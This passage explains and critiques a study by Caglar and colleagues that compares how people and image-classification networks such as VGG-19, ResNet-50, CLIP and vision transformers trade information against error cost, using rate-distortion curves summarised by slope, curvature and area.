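1. The program infers a cost ρ(x, y) for giving answer y to a picture from category x. In general, the more rarely an observer makes a confusion, the higher its cost.
2. It calculates the answers of an ideal system that passes on as little information as possible:

   q(y | x) ∝ p(y) e^(−λρ(x, y))

Here p(y) is how often the system gives answer y overall. A larger λ makes errors with high penalties rarer but requires more bits. The analysis varies λ from 0.1 to 1,000 and plots the number of bits against the average penalty for errors.

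Caglar and colleagues summarise the resulting curve by its slope, its curvature and the area under it. The slope is the number of extra bits needed to reduce the average cost by one unit, and the curvature is the variance of the slope along the curve. For example, the curvature is 0 if a one-unit reduction takes 2 bits everywhere, and 1 if it takes 1 bit along half of the curve and 3 along the other half. They interpret low curvature as a gradual trade-off and high curvature as an abrupt one, and treat the area as a measure of efficiency.

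They also compared training regimes, using three standard networks and several versions of ResNet-50 trained from random weights:

| Training | Accuracy compared with people | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19) | About the same | Steeper | Higher |
| A distorted version of the training set | Lower | Steeper, but closer to people | Higher, but closer to people |
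| A single distortion, or several distortions | Higher | About the same | Lower |

Accuracy in the first row can be similar despite the large gap in noise because the comparison covers many conditions, including some where people and networks had always done about equally well. Training on one or several distortions made networks more accurate than people but moved their curvature past the human value. The paper's discussion calls this curvature still too high, although it is below people's in the reported statistics.

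Among the newer models, CLIP was about as accurate as people but had a steeper slope and higher curvature. Vision transformers did not differ reliably from people in curvature. Caglar and colleagues conclude that people and networks compress information differently, and that no model or training regime combined a human-like gradual trade-off with high efficiency.

The evidence for different internal processes is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The curves are calculated from observers' answers and inferred costs, not from direct measurements of information in a brain or network. To connect the curves with internal processes, Caglar and colleagues checked whether each summary of a network's curve tracked how differently its late layers responded to different categories. After they removed the effect of accuracy, the area under the curve still did (a partial correlation of 0.41), but curvature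 did not (0.04). This test therefore does not link curvature, the feature that separates many networks from people, to a network's internal workings.

Curvature was higher in observers whose inferred costs were more concentrated in a few confusions. The standard networks tended to give the same answer to most noisy pictures, which may therefore explain part of their high curvature. The networks trained on one distortion in 2018 spread their answers almost evenly, which would fit the low curvature in the last row.

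Noise training made the pictures that were hard for VGG-19 more like those that are hard for people, while related training moved ResNet-50's curvature past that of people. Both results can be true because a network can confuse cats with dogs as often as people do but on different cats, which confusion tables would not show. The training also differed, since VGG-19 had already been trained on ordinary photographs and its noise training still included clean pictures. Testing one noise-trained network with both measures would show whether the disagreement comes from the measures or from the training.
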